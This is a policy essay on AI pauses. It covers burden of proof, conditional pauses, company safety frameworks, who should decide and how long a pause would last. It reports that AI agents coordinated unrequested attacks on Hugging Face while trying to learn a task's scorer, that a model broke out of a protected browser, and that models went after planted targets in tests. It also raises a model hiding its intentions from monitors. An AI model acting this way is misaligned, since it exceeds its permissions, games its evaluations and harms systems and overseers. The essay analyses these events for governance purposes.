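A government cannot choose a date that suits both the patient and the 20-year-old, but it can make the wait less harmful for the patient. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would let researchers keep using specialised AI to look for new drugs. The more of superintelligence's medical benefits these tools can provide, the less the patient loses by waiting for it.

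## What evidence should start a pause, and who must prove the case

A government deciding whether to start a pause will have test results, reports of a few incidents and experts who disagree. Unlike the patient and the 20-year-old, who knew they faced a 20% risk now or 18% in a year, it won't know the odds. It needs to know in advance what to do if the evidence is inconclusive.

### Proceed until shown dangerous, or wait until shown safe

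The burden of proof falls on whoever loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In a criminal trial, that is the prosecution, so jurors with reasonable doubts must acquit. The burden falls on people who want a pause if AI companies may proceed until someone shows that their work is dangerous, and on the companies if they must wait until someone shows that it is safe.

A company that wants to sell a new medicine must first show that it is safe. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application for the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for better safety data instead of approving the drug. She did not need proof that it was harmful, and she had none. In other countries, more than 10,000 babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide were born with severe defects.

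A company can release most software, such as a spreadsheet program, without first proving it safe, and repair faults as customers report them. This works well because most faults do little damage and the company can send everyone a repair overnight. Regulators want evidence of safety before release when faults can kill, as in aircraft controls or pacemakers.

AI companies have mostly worked like software companies, and the medical model would be hard for them to copy. A drug trial measures harm in a few thousand volunteers, but nobody can run a trial of a global catastrophe. AI can also cause harm before release, unlike a drug kept in the laboratory. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing.

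The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is neither strong nor negligible. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a training run is dangerous. The run goes ahead if opponents must show that danger is more likely than not, but it waits if the company must bring the chance below 1%. Under either rule, the run would wait if the chance were 60% and go ahead if it were 0.5%. The right cut-off depends on how bad each mistake would be. If allowing a dangerous run is 99 times as bad as stopping a safe one, the government should stop any run with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. Weak evidence can therefore justify a pause when the possible harm is very large.

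### The precautionary principle

The idea of acting before the evidence is complete has a long history in environmental law. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed to a weak version of the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against damage that might be serious or irreversible. A strong version forbids any activity that might cause serious harm until its supporters have shown that it is safe.

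The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything, including doing nothing. A moratorium on AI might delay a cure or let a careless rival take the lead, so its supporters would have to prove that it was safe too. They could not, so the principle would rule out both the moratorium and the alternative. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice the risks on only one side. The weak version avoids this problem, but while it allows a government to pause on uncertain evidence, it doesn't specify when it should.

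One reply is that only one of the two mistakes can be corrected. A government that waits a year can still allow the technology next year, but it cannot undo the decision to allow a fatal one. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value." Sunstein accepts a version of this argument and has defended paying extra to avoid irreversible harm. The same reasoning applies to smaller decisions. A company can withdraw a model that customers use through its app, but it cannot recall one that thousands of people have downloaded.

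Delay can also cause irreversible harm. A seriously ill patient may die during a pause, and a country that loses its lead may never regain it. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to pause only if the pause is likely to bring better information or better safeguards, and these are worth more than what people permanently lose by waiting.

### How quickly to adopt a technology that might be dangerous

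In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model an economy in which each sector can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. Nobody knows at first whether the new technology will cause a disaster. If it does, some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. The longer the technology goes without a disaster, the more confident people become that it is safe.

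A simplified version shows how the pieces fit together. Let μ₀ be the initial chance that the technology is dangerous, and suppose a dangerous technology causes disasters at an average rate of λ a year. After t years without one, the chance that it is dangerous has fallen to

μ(t) = μ₀e^(−λt) / (1 − μ₀ + μ₀e^(−λt))

A sector should switch once μ(t) × λ × L is less than 1, where L is the sector's loss in a disaster, measured in years of the technology's benefits. Suppose μ₀ is 20% and λ is 0.5, or one disaster every two years on average. These losses are invented:

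| Sector | Loss in a disaster (L) | Switch when the chance of danger is below | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 5 years of benefits | 40% | None |
| Hospitals | 20 years | 10% | 1.6 years |
| Power grid | 100 years | 2% | 5 years |

Translators can adopt generative AI at once, while power grid operators wait and everyone learns from the translators' experience. In Acemoglu and Lensman's full model, the best adoption path for the whole economy also starts slowly and then speeds up. Unregulated companies adopt the technology too early because they do not pay for all the damage they might cause. A uniform tax across sectors helps, but it is generally not enough because some sectors are more dangerous than others.

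Their most surprising result is that a technology that improves faster can deserve slower adoption if the damage it does grows with its productivity. Suppose people discount the future at 5% a year. A permanent yearly loss that grows by 1% a year is then worth 25 times the first year's loss, but one that grows by 3% is worth 50 times. Faster growth therefore makes the irreversible loss larger compared with the benefits of one more year.

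The model is a better argument for gradual use than for a halt to training. It also assumes that people survive disasters and learn from them. If a dangerous AI system could hide its intentions until it was strong enough to act on them, several years without a disaster would be much weaker evidence of safety than the formula implies.

### Pausing when a model fails a test

The 2023 open letter called for companies to pause regardless of what their models could do. Some safety researchers preferred a conditional pause, which would start only when a test showed that a model had dangerous abilities. For example, a regulator might test whether a model can copy itself to other computers and keep itself running, and stop development once the model can reliably do most of the steps.

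A later pause gives researchers more capable models to study, which is why Amodei thought a pause in 2023 would be premature. It is also easier to agree on, since few people would defend building a system known to be very dangerous, and no company has to give up anything it is already doing. But the test has to detect the danger in time, and companies have more chance to manipulate a test than a fixed limit on training. Governments could also take years to negotiate a treaty. If they waited for a failed test before starting, they would probably be too late, so they would need to set up much of a conditional pause in advance.

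Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, set out in 2023 how a whole industry could respond to one failed test:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as finding security flaws or designing biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it and any similar model. The developer also restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.
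3. The developer or an auditor tells the other developers, who take the same measures.
4. The first developer isolates the model, protects it from theft, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Companies resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds.

The scheme could rest on public pressure, an agreement between companies, a single auditor who tests everyone's models, or a law. An agreement between companies might be illegal because competition law restricts deals between rivals to hold back products. Alaga and Schuett think using a third party, such as an auditor, could avoid some of this problem. They also cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that companies should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous abilities in their models.

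The respondents behind that figure may still disagree a lot, because they did not have to say what "sufficiently dangerous" meant. Alaga and Schuett also leave this open, along with how similar another model must be before its developer has to stop. They want a high threshold because pausing is so disruptive, but not so high that dangerous models pass.

Suppose one frontier model in 20 is dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 100 models, it would flag four or five dangerous ones and nine or ten harmless ones. If each flag started a pause, about two pauses in three would be mistakes, and each mistake would stop several companies. If a model had to fail two independent tests before a pause, about four pauses in five would be justified, but 19% of dangerous models would get through instead of 10%. A reasonable compromise would be for the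 model's developer to stop after one failed test and for other companies to stop after a second test confirmed the result.

### What companies have promised

The safety frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit contain some conditional pauses. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compared twelve of these frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. On the promise to halt development if safeguards fell short, four companies scored 50% and the other eight scored 25% or less.

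| Company scoring 50% | What it promised | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | To "halt further development" at its Critical level of ability | Nothing about withdrawing models already in use |
| Anthropic | To pause training of more capable models | Weaker wording about release |
| Meta | To stop development if safeguards failed | Applied only if the model "uniquely" made a disaster possible |
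| xAI | That it "may" temporarily shut a system down | xAI could choose not to |

These scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents. The wording still matters because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and a violation is harder to show when the framework says "may" instead of "will". xAI changed "will" to "may" in several places between February and August 2025.

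Anthropic has since dropped its promise, in a February 2026 policy rewrite that Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful companies would take the lead and it could no longer do useful safety research. The old promise also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because admitting it could trigger a costly pause. That incentive mattered more as the tests became less clear. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said it was becoming hard to confidently rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research.

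Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the old policy already let it weaken its safeguards if rivals lacked similar ones. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also welcome the risk reports that Anthropic now publishes, though the company still largely assesses itself.

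The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* promises delays in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own measures match theirs.

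Suppose instead that Anthropic and a rival each have such a model and neither can show that its model is safe. Anthropic has no clear lead and the rival has no strong safety measures, so Anthropic's policy does not require a delay, although the company says it would "strongly consider" one. If the rival had the same policy, each company could carry on because the other did. A law or an enforceable agreement would be most useful in this case.

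OpenAI had to apply its own promise in August. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI acted before anyone had proved the danger, but it paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

In an 18 August addition to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned run was still on hold. The company restarted a large run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged the safeguards good enough for release.

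This was a real pause, and OpenAI says it caused great cost and delay. It was narrower than "halt further development" suggests, because some work on Astra continued. OpenAI also decided for itself when the safeguards were adequate. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting its framework, so it was changing the rules while it applied them. Its announcements did roughly what Alaga and Schuett's third step requires of the first developer, but no agreement obliged its competitors to stop.

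*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a proposal that would require developers to show at each new threshold that their safeguards are adequate before going further. This would put the burden of proof on the companies, but OpenAI has not said where the first threshold should be or how a company would pass it.

### Incidents as triggers

An accident can start a pause even if earlier tests did not. In March 2019, regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after its second fatal crash in five months. American officials held out for three days, until new data showed that the two flights had followed similar paths, and then grounded only that model.

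AI incidents are harder to use this way. Nobody can say as precisely which other models share the fault that led to the Hugging Face attack. Companies that monitor their agents closely will also find more incidents, so automatically pausing after every incident would punish the more careful companies. Waiting for serious harm would avoid false alarms, but the pause would come too late for the worst dangers. A regulator could instead require companies to report near misses, pause the activity involved, and extend the pause to others only if an investigation found that they had the same weakness.

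Amodei treats the Hugging Face attack as a reason for every frontier company to slow down. The argument depends on several premises:

1. In July 2026, a large group of AI agents worked together on attacks that nobody had asked for.
2. AI is now advancing much faster, mainly because AI helps to build its successors.
3. A future group could be far more capable and about as badly behaved.
4. Within 6 to 12 months, such a group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
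5. Slowing down would give companies time to prevent this.

METR's investigation supports the first premise well. Amodei slightly overstates how unrelated the targets were to the agents' task, since the agents were mainly trying to learn how the task's scorer worked, but this does little to weaken the argument.

There is also good evidence of rapid progress, at least in hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released shortly before the attack, was below the Critical level, and Astra reached it within weeks. OpenAI reports that Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the computer running it. On a test of 20 recent security flaws, Astra did much better than Sol with far less computation and found two previously unknown flaws. The comparison does not show how much of this progress came from AI doing AI research, but the danger depends more on the speed of progress than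 on its cause.

The third premise is more doubtful. OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face attack, with tempting targets placed around very hard tasks. Sol went after them in 56% of trials and Astra in none. If that result holds outside the test, behaviour improved as capability rose. However, OpenAI was testing its own model on a kind of misbehaviour it already knew about. Even 300 trials without an attack would be compatible with a true rate of 1%. Among 30,000 agents, that rate would mean 300 attackers, and the message board in July began with a single agent.

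Better monitoring also weakens the third premise. In July the agents attacked Hugging Face three days after setting up the message board. OpenAI now aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and expects staff to stop the activity if they cannot rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes. It believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, but it had not applied its monitoring to every internal run. Other companies may have similar gaps.

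The fourth premise has the least support. Amodei presents it as a worry, and the 6 to 12 months run from September 2026, so it is still untested. Breaking into one browser is much easier than controlling millions of different machines while their owners try to remove the intruder. NotPetya, one of the most destructive cyberattacks so far, did about $10 billion of damage in 2017, so Amodei is imagining an attack tens of times worse. Astra's results make such an attack easier to believe in than it was in July, but they don't show whether it is 6 or 36 months away.

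The fifth premise depends on what companies do during a pause. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. OpenAI's two-week pause is modest evidence that extra time can help, since the company used it to isolate its test environments and extend its monitoring. But these are mostly security repairs, so we can't infer much from them about how long it would take to make a much more capable model trustworthy.

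The argument justifies outside inspectors, better isolation and a temporary stop to test runs like the one in July. A regulator who used it to halt all frontier training would be relying mainly on the fourth premise. That could still be reasonable if the rules required developers to show their work is safe, since nobody has shown that the premise is false.

### Preparing society instead

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put less weight on finding the right trigger. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what models can do. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this leads to superintelligence. They want governments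 to reform their institutions, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

Resilience means being able to withstand an attack or recover from it. Hospitals can replace old software, banks can keep working backups and governments can improve their surveillance for new diseases. These measures would be useful even if Amodei's forecast is wrong, so a government can start on them before settling who has to prove what. Hugging Face showed resilience on a small scale in July, when it detected and contained the attack without OpenAI's help.

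Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also see a growing gap between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. This gap is a good reason to doubt that AI will transform law or management overnight. It is less reassuring about hacking, because an agent can check at once whether it has broken into a computer. Slow organisations also make hacking more dangerous, since a hospital that takes two years to update its software stays exposed throughout.

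Resilience would do less against a model that took control of its developer's data centre, or against a weapon for which nobody had a defence. Someone who thinks these dangers are close will want a pause as well. A partial pause can also help with the repairs. When OpenAI prepared Astra for release, it planned to give its most advanced hacking abilities first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders, so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems.

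## Who should decide

OpenAI may have been right to hold back work on Astra in August and to clear it for release weeks later, but that doesn't show OpenAI should have been the one to make either decision.

Arguments about who should decide on an AI moratorium often confuse the right to decide with the competence to decide. A person or body has the right if those who must live with the decision have good reason to accept it as binding, even when they think it is a mistake, and has the competence if they are likely to choose well. A patient may refuse an operation without knowing any medicine, and even the best surgeon in the country needs the patient's permission to operate. Nobody who might decide on a moratorium clearly has both the right and the competence.

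### The companies

A company can stop developing a model for any reason without anyone's permission, much as biologists held back some of their own gene-splicing experiments in 1974–75. If it risks only its own money, it can reasonably claim the same freedom to continue. But it has no right to decide how much risk of dying in an AI catastrophe other people should bear, just as a factory owner has no right to decide how much poison the neighbours should breathe.

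The companies have a better claim to competence, because insiders often see a danger long before others can. The attack on Hugging Face came mostly from a model that outsiders had no chance to test. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, chief executives, co-founders and chief scientists were among those who signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July. The office also describes a bill, written in response, that would have a federal testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), track how far AI systems can develop their successors by themselves. The government presumably cannot see this yet, or Congress would have little need for the bill.

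Dario Amodei makes a fuller case for careful companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. A careful company can also improve its rivals. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice. He still rejects a pause, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic would therefore decide for itself when to stop.

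Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet at George Washington University, had already replied to Amodei's September essay with *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He accepts that Amodei is sincere and that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. In his view, all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, which could revise them whenever they got in its way. He writes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public", referring to Anthropic's planned share sale.

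Karpf's best example is the outside evaluators whom Amodei wants to place inside each company. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work alongside staff at some banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn about as much, Anthropic's investors will probably be paying them. If they earn $80,000 for work that needs the same skills, they will sooner or later apply for a job there. Karpf expects something like the relationship between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved its books.

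This objection concerns the insiders' independence, not their knowledge. METR's investigation of the July attack gives it some support, since OpenAI let the investigators in but decided what they could investigate. Amodei has since answered part of the objection. In November he proposed a law with five elements, including independent audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. A law would provide the government force that Karpf said was missing.

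But companies also try to shape the laws that will bind them. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, found the draft much weaker than a bill already before Congress. He thought the draft might even make it legally harder than it is today to keep a dangerous model off the market. A company may know better than anyone what its model can do and still be a poor judge of the rules it should follow. It makes sense to require companies to report what they see and to let them stop whenever they like, but to have someone else decide whether they may continue.

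### Experts

A panel of independent scientists would have much of the companies' knowledge and less of their financial interest, but knowledge alone wouldn't give the panel authority. The philosopher David Estlund answers experts who think it does with "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Experts can gain the right to decide if someone who already has it delegates it to them. Legislatures do this when they set up a drug regulator or a central bank, and they can take the power back.

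Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked experts who should set the limits for AI. The project brought together researchers from Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. They invited 379 people, of whom 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts and the other 111 were AI researchers from outside it. In the autumn of 2024, 166 of them responded to at least some of 98 statements, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Between 126 and 128 answered these:

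| Who should set thresholds? | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, but eventually governments | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society, affected people and others | 1.08 |

The experts clearly distrust the companies. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set scored 1.54, the second highest of all 98 statements. The experts' preference for panels is harder to interpret, because a panel that includes everyone is easy to like and the statement included no rule for how the panel would decide. Suppose a panel has five members, one each from government, industry, universities, civil society and the affected public, and only the industry member opposes a pause. The pause would go ahead by majority vote,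 but the industry member could block it if the decision had to be unanimous.

The survey also asked whose views the people setting thresholds should hear. Academic and research institutions scored highest, at 1.43, though academics were also the largest group of respondents. AI companies scored 1.12, slightly more than the people most affected by the risks, at 1.04. The general public came last, at 0.66. Some respondents worried that the public, including the people most affected, often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much. Those are doubts about competence, and the survey did not ask separately who has a right to be heard, so the public's low score need not mean that the experts think it has no such right.

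Alongside the survey, the OECD ran a consultation on its website, open to anyone, with six open-ended questions. It advertised the consultation through a blog post, email and LinkedIn, and 45 people took part, at least three of whom had also answered the expert survey. Twelve participants stressed expert assessment and eight stressed consulting the public. Their comments are useful, but they are very weak evidence of public opinion because they come from people who were interested enough to respond.

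Experts are most useful on questions with a technical answer, such as whether a monitor catches a misbehaving model, but they have no special authority on how much risk a cure for cancer is worth. They also disagree about when to stop. The second most divisive statement in the survey was about whether capability thresholds should determine when developers pause. A government that left the decision to experts would still have to choose them, and some of the researchers invited to this survey worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

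### National governments

An elected government has a stronger claim to decide. Voters chose it and can remove it, and its laws bind companies that would never agree to a pause. In September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026). Its signatories, ranging from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies, asked Congress to let the government, not the companies, set binding safety standards.

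Competence is a weaker point. Senator Adam Schiff of California has spent four years learning about AI from researchers and companies. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) still admits to being "far from an expert" and doubts that everyone in Congress has made the same effort. Less than three months later, he introduced a bill to license frontier models. Politicians can legislate on AI without being experts, as most do on aviation, if they can set up a competent regulator. By early December, Congress had three proposals for one.

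*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares bills that would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models.

| Proposal | How the government could block a model | Who would test it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | The regulator could block a dangerous model, but there would be no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
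| MONITOR Act, from Schiff | No company could release an advanced model without approval | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | The Commerce Secretary could stop the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous | Government evaluators inside the company |

The FRONTIER Act leaves most decisions to the companies. According to the post *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, its original version, from July, combined reporting duties and annual audits with an emergency power. It covered anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, a hundred times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

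The MONITOR Act puts the burden of proof on the company. But like any rule that applies only to release, it would not have covered the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The SAFE AI Act would go further by having evaluators test a model before the company used it internally. Even this might not have prevented the attack, which happened during a test.

The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three that deals directly with pace. CAISI could require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set bounds and keep humans in charge of the work, in effect allowing it to ban fully automated AI research. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The Commerce Secretary would have this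 power almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If new models keep arriving as quickly as Astra followed GPT-5.6 Sol, companies could release several generations before those measures begin. The proposal is still a discussion draft, with one Republican sponsor.

The Trump administration already reviews frontier models without any of these laws. In July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that officials were close to finishing a framework for checking models before release. Officials called it voluntary, though it was unclear whether a company could refuse. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the result as a licensing system in all but name. The White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. So the White House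 believes the executive should have a say over what companies release, but President Trump rejects any international scheme to govern AI.

When Conner wrote, the administration had not published its framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. This makes mistakes harder to spot and also weakens the government's claim to have the right to decide. People have less reason to accept a decision as binding if they cannot read the rule behind it, and a company whose model the government blocks cannot easily show that a rival got better treatment.

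The risk of favouritism may be the most serious objection to letting a national government decide. All three bills would give the power to the Commerce Department, whose recent record on AI chips is not reassuring. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts a New York Times investigation which found that the department had approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips or assemble servers with them. Some of these companies had ties to blacklisted firms or to suppliers of China's military. The approvals followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was close to Trump. When Huang resigned in November over an affair with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, Trump pressed the board to reinstate him, and it did.

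A president who takes such an interest in one company might also pressure the official who decides whether its model is safe. Published standards and a right of appeal would help. A regulator whose head the president could not easily dismiss would also help, although voters would then find it harder to hold anyone responsible for a bad decision.

### The public

A democratic government gets its right to decide from its citizens, and on a matter this large it might be better to ask them directly. They would bear the risks of going ahead and the losses from stopping, and they have not consented to either just by using chatbots.

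A citizens' assembly on AI could consider how much risk people should run and for what benefits, and leave the measurements to specialists. The usual objection is that most people cannot read a model's test results, but courts trust jurors who cannot analyse DNA to reach a verdict after hearing from people who can. Ireland did something similar in 2016 and 2017, when 99 randomly chosen citizens spent several weekends hearing evidence about abortion before the country held a referendum. An assembly would need more time than a government has after an alarming test result, so it is better suited to setting the rules in advance than to applying them in an emergency.

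Polls are quicker, but their results depend heavily on how the question is worded. In April 2023, soon after the first open letter, the research group Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults about a pause on certain kinds of AI research. It estimated that 51% of the public would support a pause and 25% would oppose it, with most of the rest neutral. YouGov had recently asked several versions of the question and found support of 58% to 61% and opposition of 19% to 23%. Rethink Priorities thought its own, more neutral wording might explain the gap. Supporters outnumbered opponents in every version, by 26 points in the Rethink Priorities poll and by about 40 in YouGov's.

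In the autumn of 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults. It reported that 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. Another problem is that the 64% combines people who want a moratorium with people who want a permanent ban. Both groups oppose building it now, but they would disagree once there was convincing evidence that it was safe.

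In an invented example, 20 of 100 voters never want superintelligence, 45 would allow it once it is proven safe, and 35 would go ahead now under ordinary rules. A pollster who asks whether companies should wait for proof of safety gets 65 in favour, while one who asks about a permanent ban gets 20. If a third asks whether American companies should wait while Chinese ones carry on, and 25 of the 45 who want proof of safety say no, support for waiting falls to 40. A campaigner, a company and a newspaper could each publish a different but accurate figure, even though no voter had changed their mind about AI.

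The most recent evidence from voters is vaguer still. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll from the November 2026 elections in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Those voters cared about the issue, but someone worried about electricity bills would have given the same answer as someone worried about extinction. Hashim and colleagues mention a newer poll for the news site Transformer, which found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. A slowdown could mean anything from Amodei's pacing to a complete halt. These polls are good evidence that Americans would accept a pause of some kind, but anyone who wants "strong public buy-in" before a pause ends will need to ask voters a more precise question.

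### Everyone affected, and an international body

All these polls surveyed only Americans. The United States has about 4% of the world's population and China about 17%, so nearly four in five people live in neither country, and an AI catastrophe could kill them too.

Political scientist Robert Dahl's *After the Revolution?* (1970) gave the classic statement of what is now called the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have a right to take part in that government. People often apply it in small ways. For example, a town that plans a rubbish dump beside its border usually has to listen to the residents on the other side.

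Taken literally, the principle would give nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything, as Robert Goodin, another political theorist, concluded in 2007. Almost any decision affects some foreigners, and nobody can know in advance exactly whom it will affect. Most people would find a worldwide vote on a town's parking charges absurd. Such a vote is much less absurd for a technology that might kill everyone, because that decision really does affect the whole world.

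The principle implies that the American and Chinese governments should not settle the matter without people in countries like Kenya or Peru, but not that the two governments should pause AI development. A Kenyan patient who needs a new drug is affected by a halt as much as by a training run, and has the same claim to a say in both decisions, though not to a veto.

The main argument that an international body has the right to decide is that it seems to give everyone a say. Barrett (2026) reported on 23 September, in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, that technology executives were urging the United Nations to act. But the United Nations represents governments, many of them unelected. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote in the General Assembly as India, with more than 1.4 billion. The United States and China each have a veto in the Security Council, which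 can issue binding orders.

An international body could probably become competent. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected nuclear sites for decades, and an AI agency could likewise hire engineers. It could also compare what happens in different countries, which no national regulator can easily do. But it would take years to set up and could inspect only where governments let it in.

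The strongest objection is that the two countries whose companies matter most would have to accept the body's decisions, and Trump has refused. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues addresses this by giving American and Chinese inspectors the final word on medium-sized training runs. This makes an agreement more likely to work but gives a Kenyan no more influence than before. According to Amodei, the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but that too would connect only two governments.

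Some other countries do have influence, because they have something that AI developers need. Taiwan could withhold chips, the Netherlands could withhold the machines that make them, and the European Union could close a large market to models it considered unsafe. This lets the Dutch press for a say in the decision in a way that Peruvians cannot, even though Peruvians have just as much to lose in a catastrophe.

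### A switch with three positions

On the left-wing site ZNetwork, the American activist and writer Michael Albert asks readers to imagine a three-position switch. The first position lets AI keep developing as it has so far. The second pauses AI until "some independent agency that meets your standards" imposes an acceptable plan for developing, regulating and using it. The third stops AI forever.

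Everyone has to live with the position of a single switch, but the second position sounds like an easy compromise, partly because each reader can imagine an agency they would trust. Albert's description of who would end the pause also changes, from "you and a committee you respect" in the first paragraph to "humanity", which has to find a safe path. Albert then wonders whether a safe path might require a fundamental change in society's institutions. That change might never come, whereas the committee might finish in a year.

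Suppose four people all choose the second position:

- An AI engineer would trust a panel of engineers and accept a 1% risk of catastrophe.
- A nurse in Ohio would trust an American regulator, but only if the risk were below 1 in 10,000.
- A farmer in Kenya would accept the nurse's limit, but only from a body in which Kenya had a vote.
- An activist would trust no agency while private companies owned the technology.

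Suppose a panel of engineers approves a plan with a risk of 0.5%. This satisfies the engineer but not the other three. If "your standards" means those of the person at the table, the pause ends only when that person is the engineer. If it means everyone's standards, the activist alone can keep the pause going for as long as companies own AI. That could be forever, and the second position would then turn into the third without anyone choosing it.

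A majority vote would avoid giving one person a veto, but the choice of agency would matter just as much. Suppose the developers improve their plan until the risk is 1 in 20,000. If an American regulator approves it, the engineer and the nurse might both agree, but two out of four is not a majority. If an international body with a Kenyan vote approves the same plan, and the engineer and the nurse trust that body too, three are in favour and the pause ends, even though the plan is no safer than before.

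Albert's phrase also blurs the difference between the right to decide and the competence to decide well. The engineer and the nurse want a competent agency that keeps the risk low enough, so better tests and safer models could win them over. The farmer also wants a vote, which better tests and safer models can't provide.

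## How long a pause would have to last

The nurse and the farmer could agree on who ends a pause and still not know how long it should last. Dario Amodei asks what anyone would do with the extra time. He writes that in 2023, slowing down to make AI safer felt like "trying to study the psychology of humans by performing experiments on bacteria", but he thinks an extra year or two would be well spent now.

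Whether a year or two is enough depends on how quickly safety research produces results. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses the model of a company catching up after a pause to work out how quick that would have to be.

### Two kinds of danger and one kind of protection

The AI Futures Project allows 18 months, at full speed, to get from AI that can do all of a company's programming to AI that beats top experts. Gan models this period, which has not started yet. Members of the project expect the programming milestone between 2027 and 2030.

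Gan treats the frontier companies as one company that divides its chips among three uses. At full speed, 45% of the chips are used to serve customers, 50% for capability research (making stronger models) and 5% for safety research. The number of chips doubles every six months, and each new model also speeds up research on the next. Progress therefore starts slowly and ends very fast, with half of it coming in the last three months.

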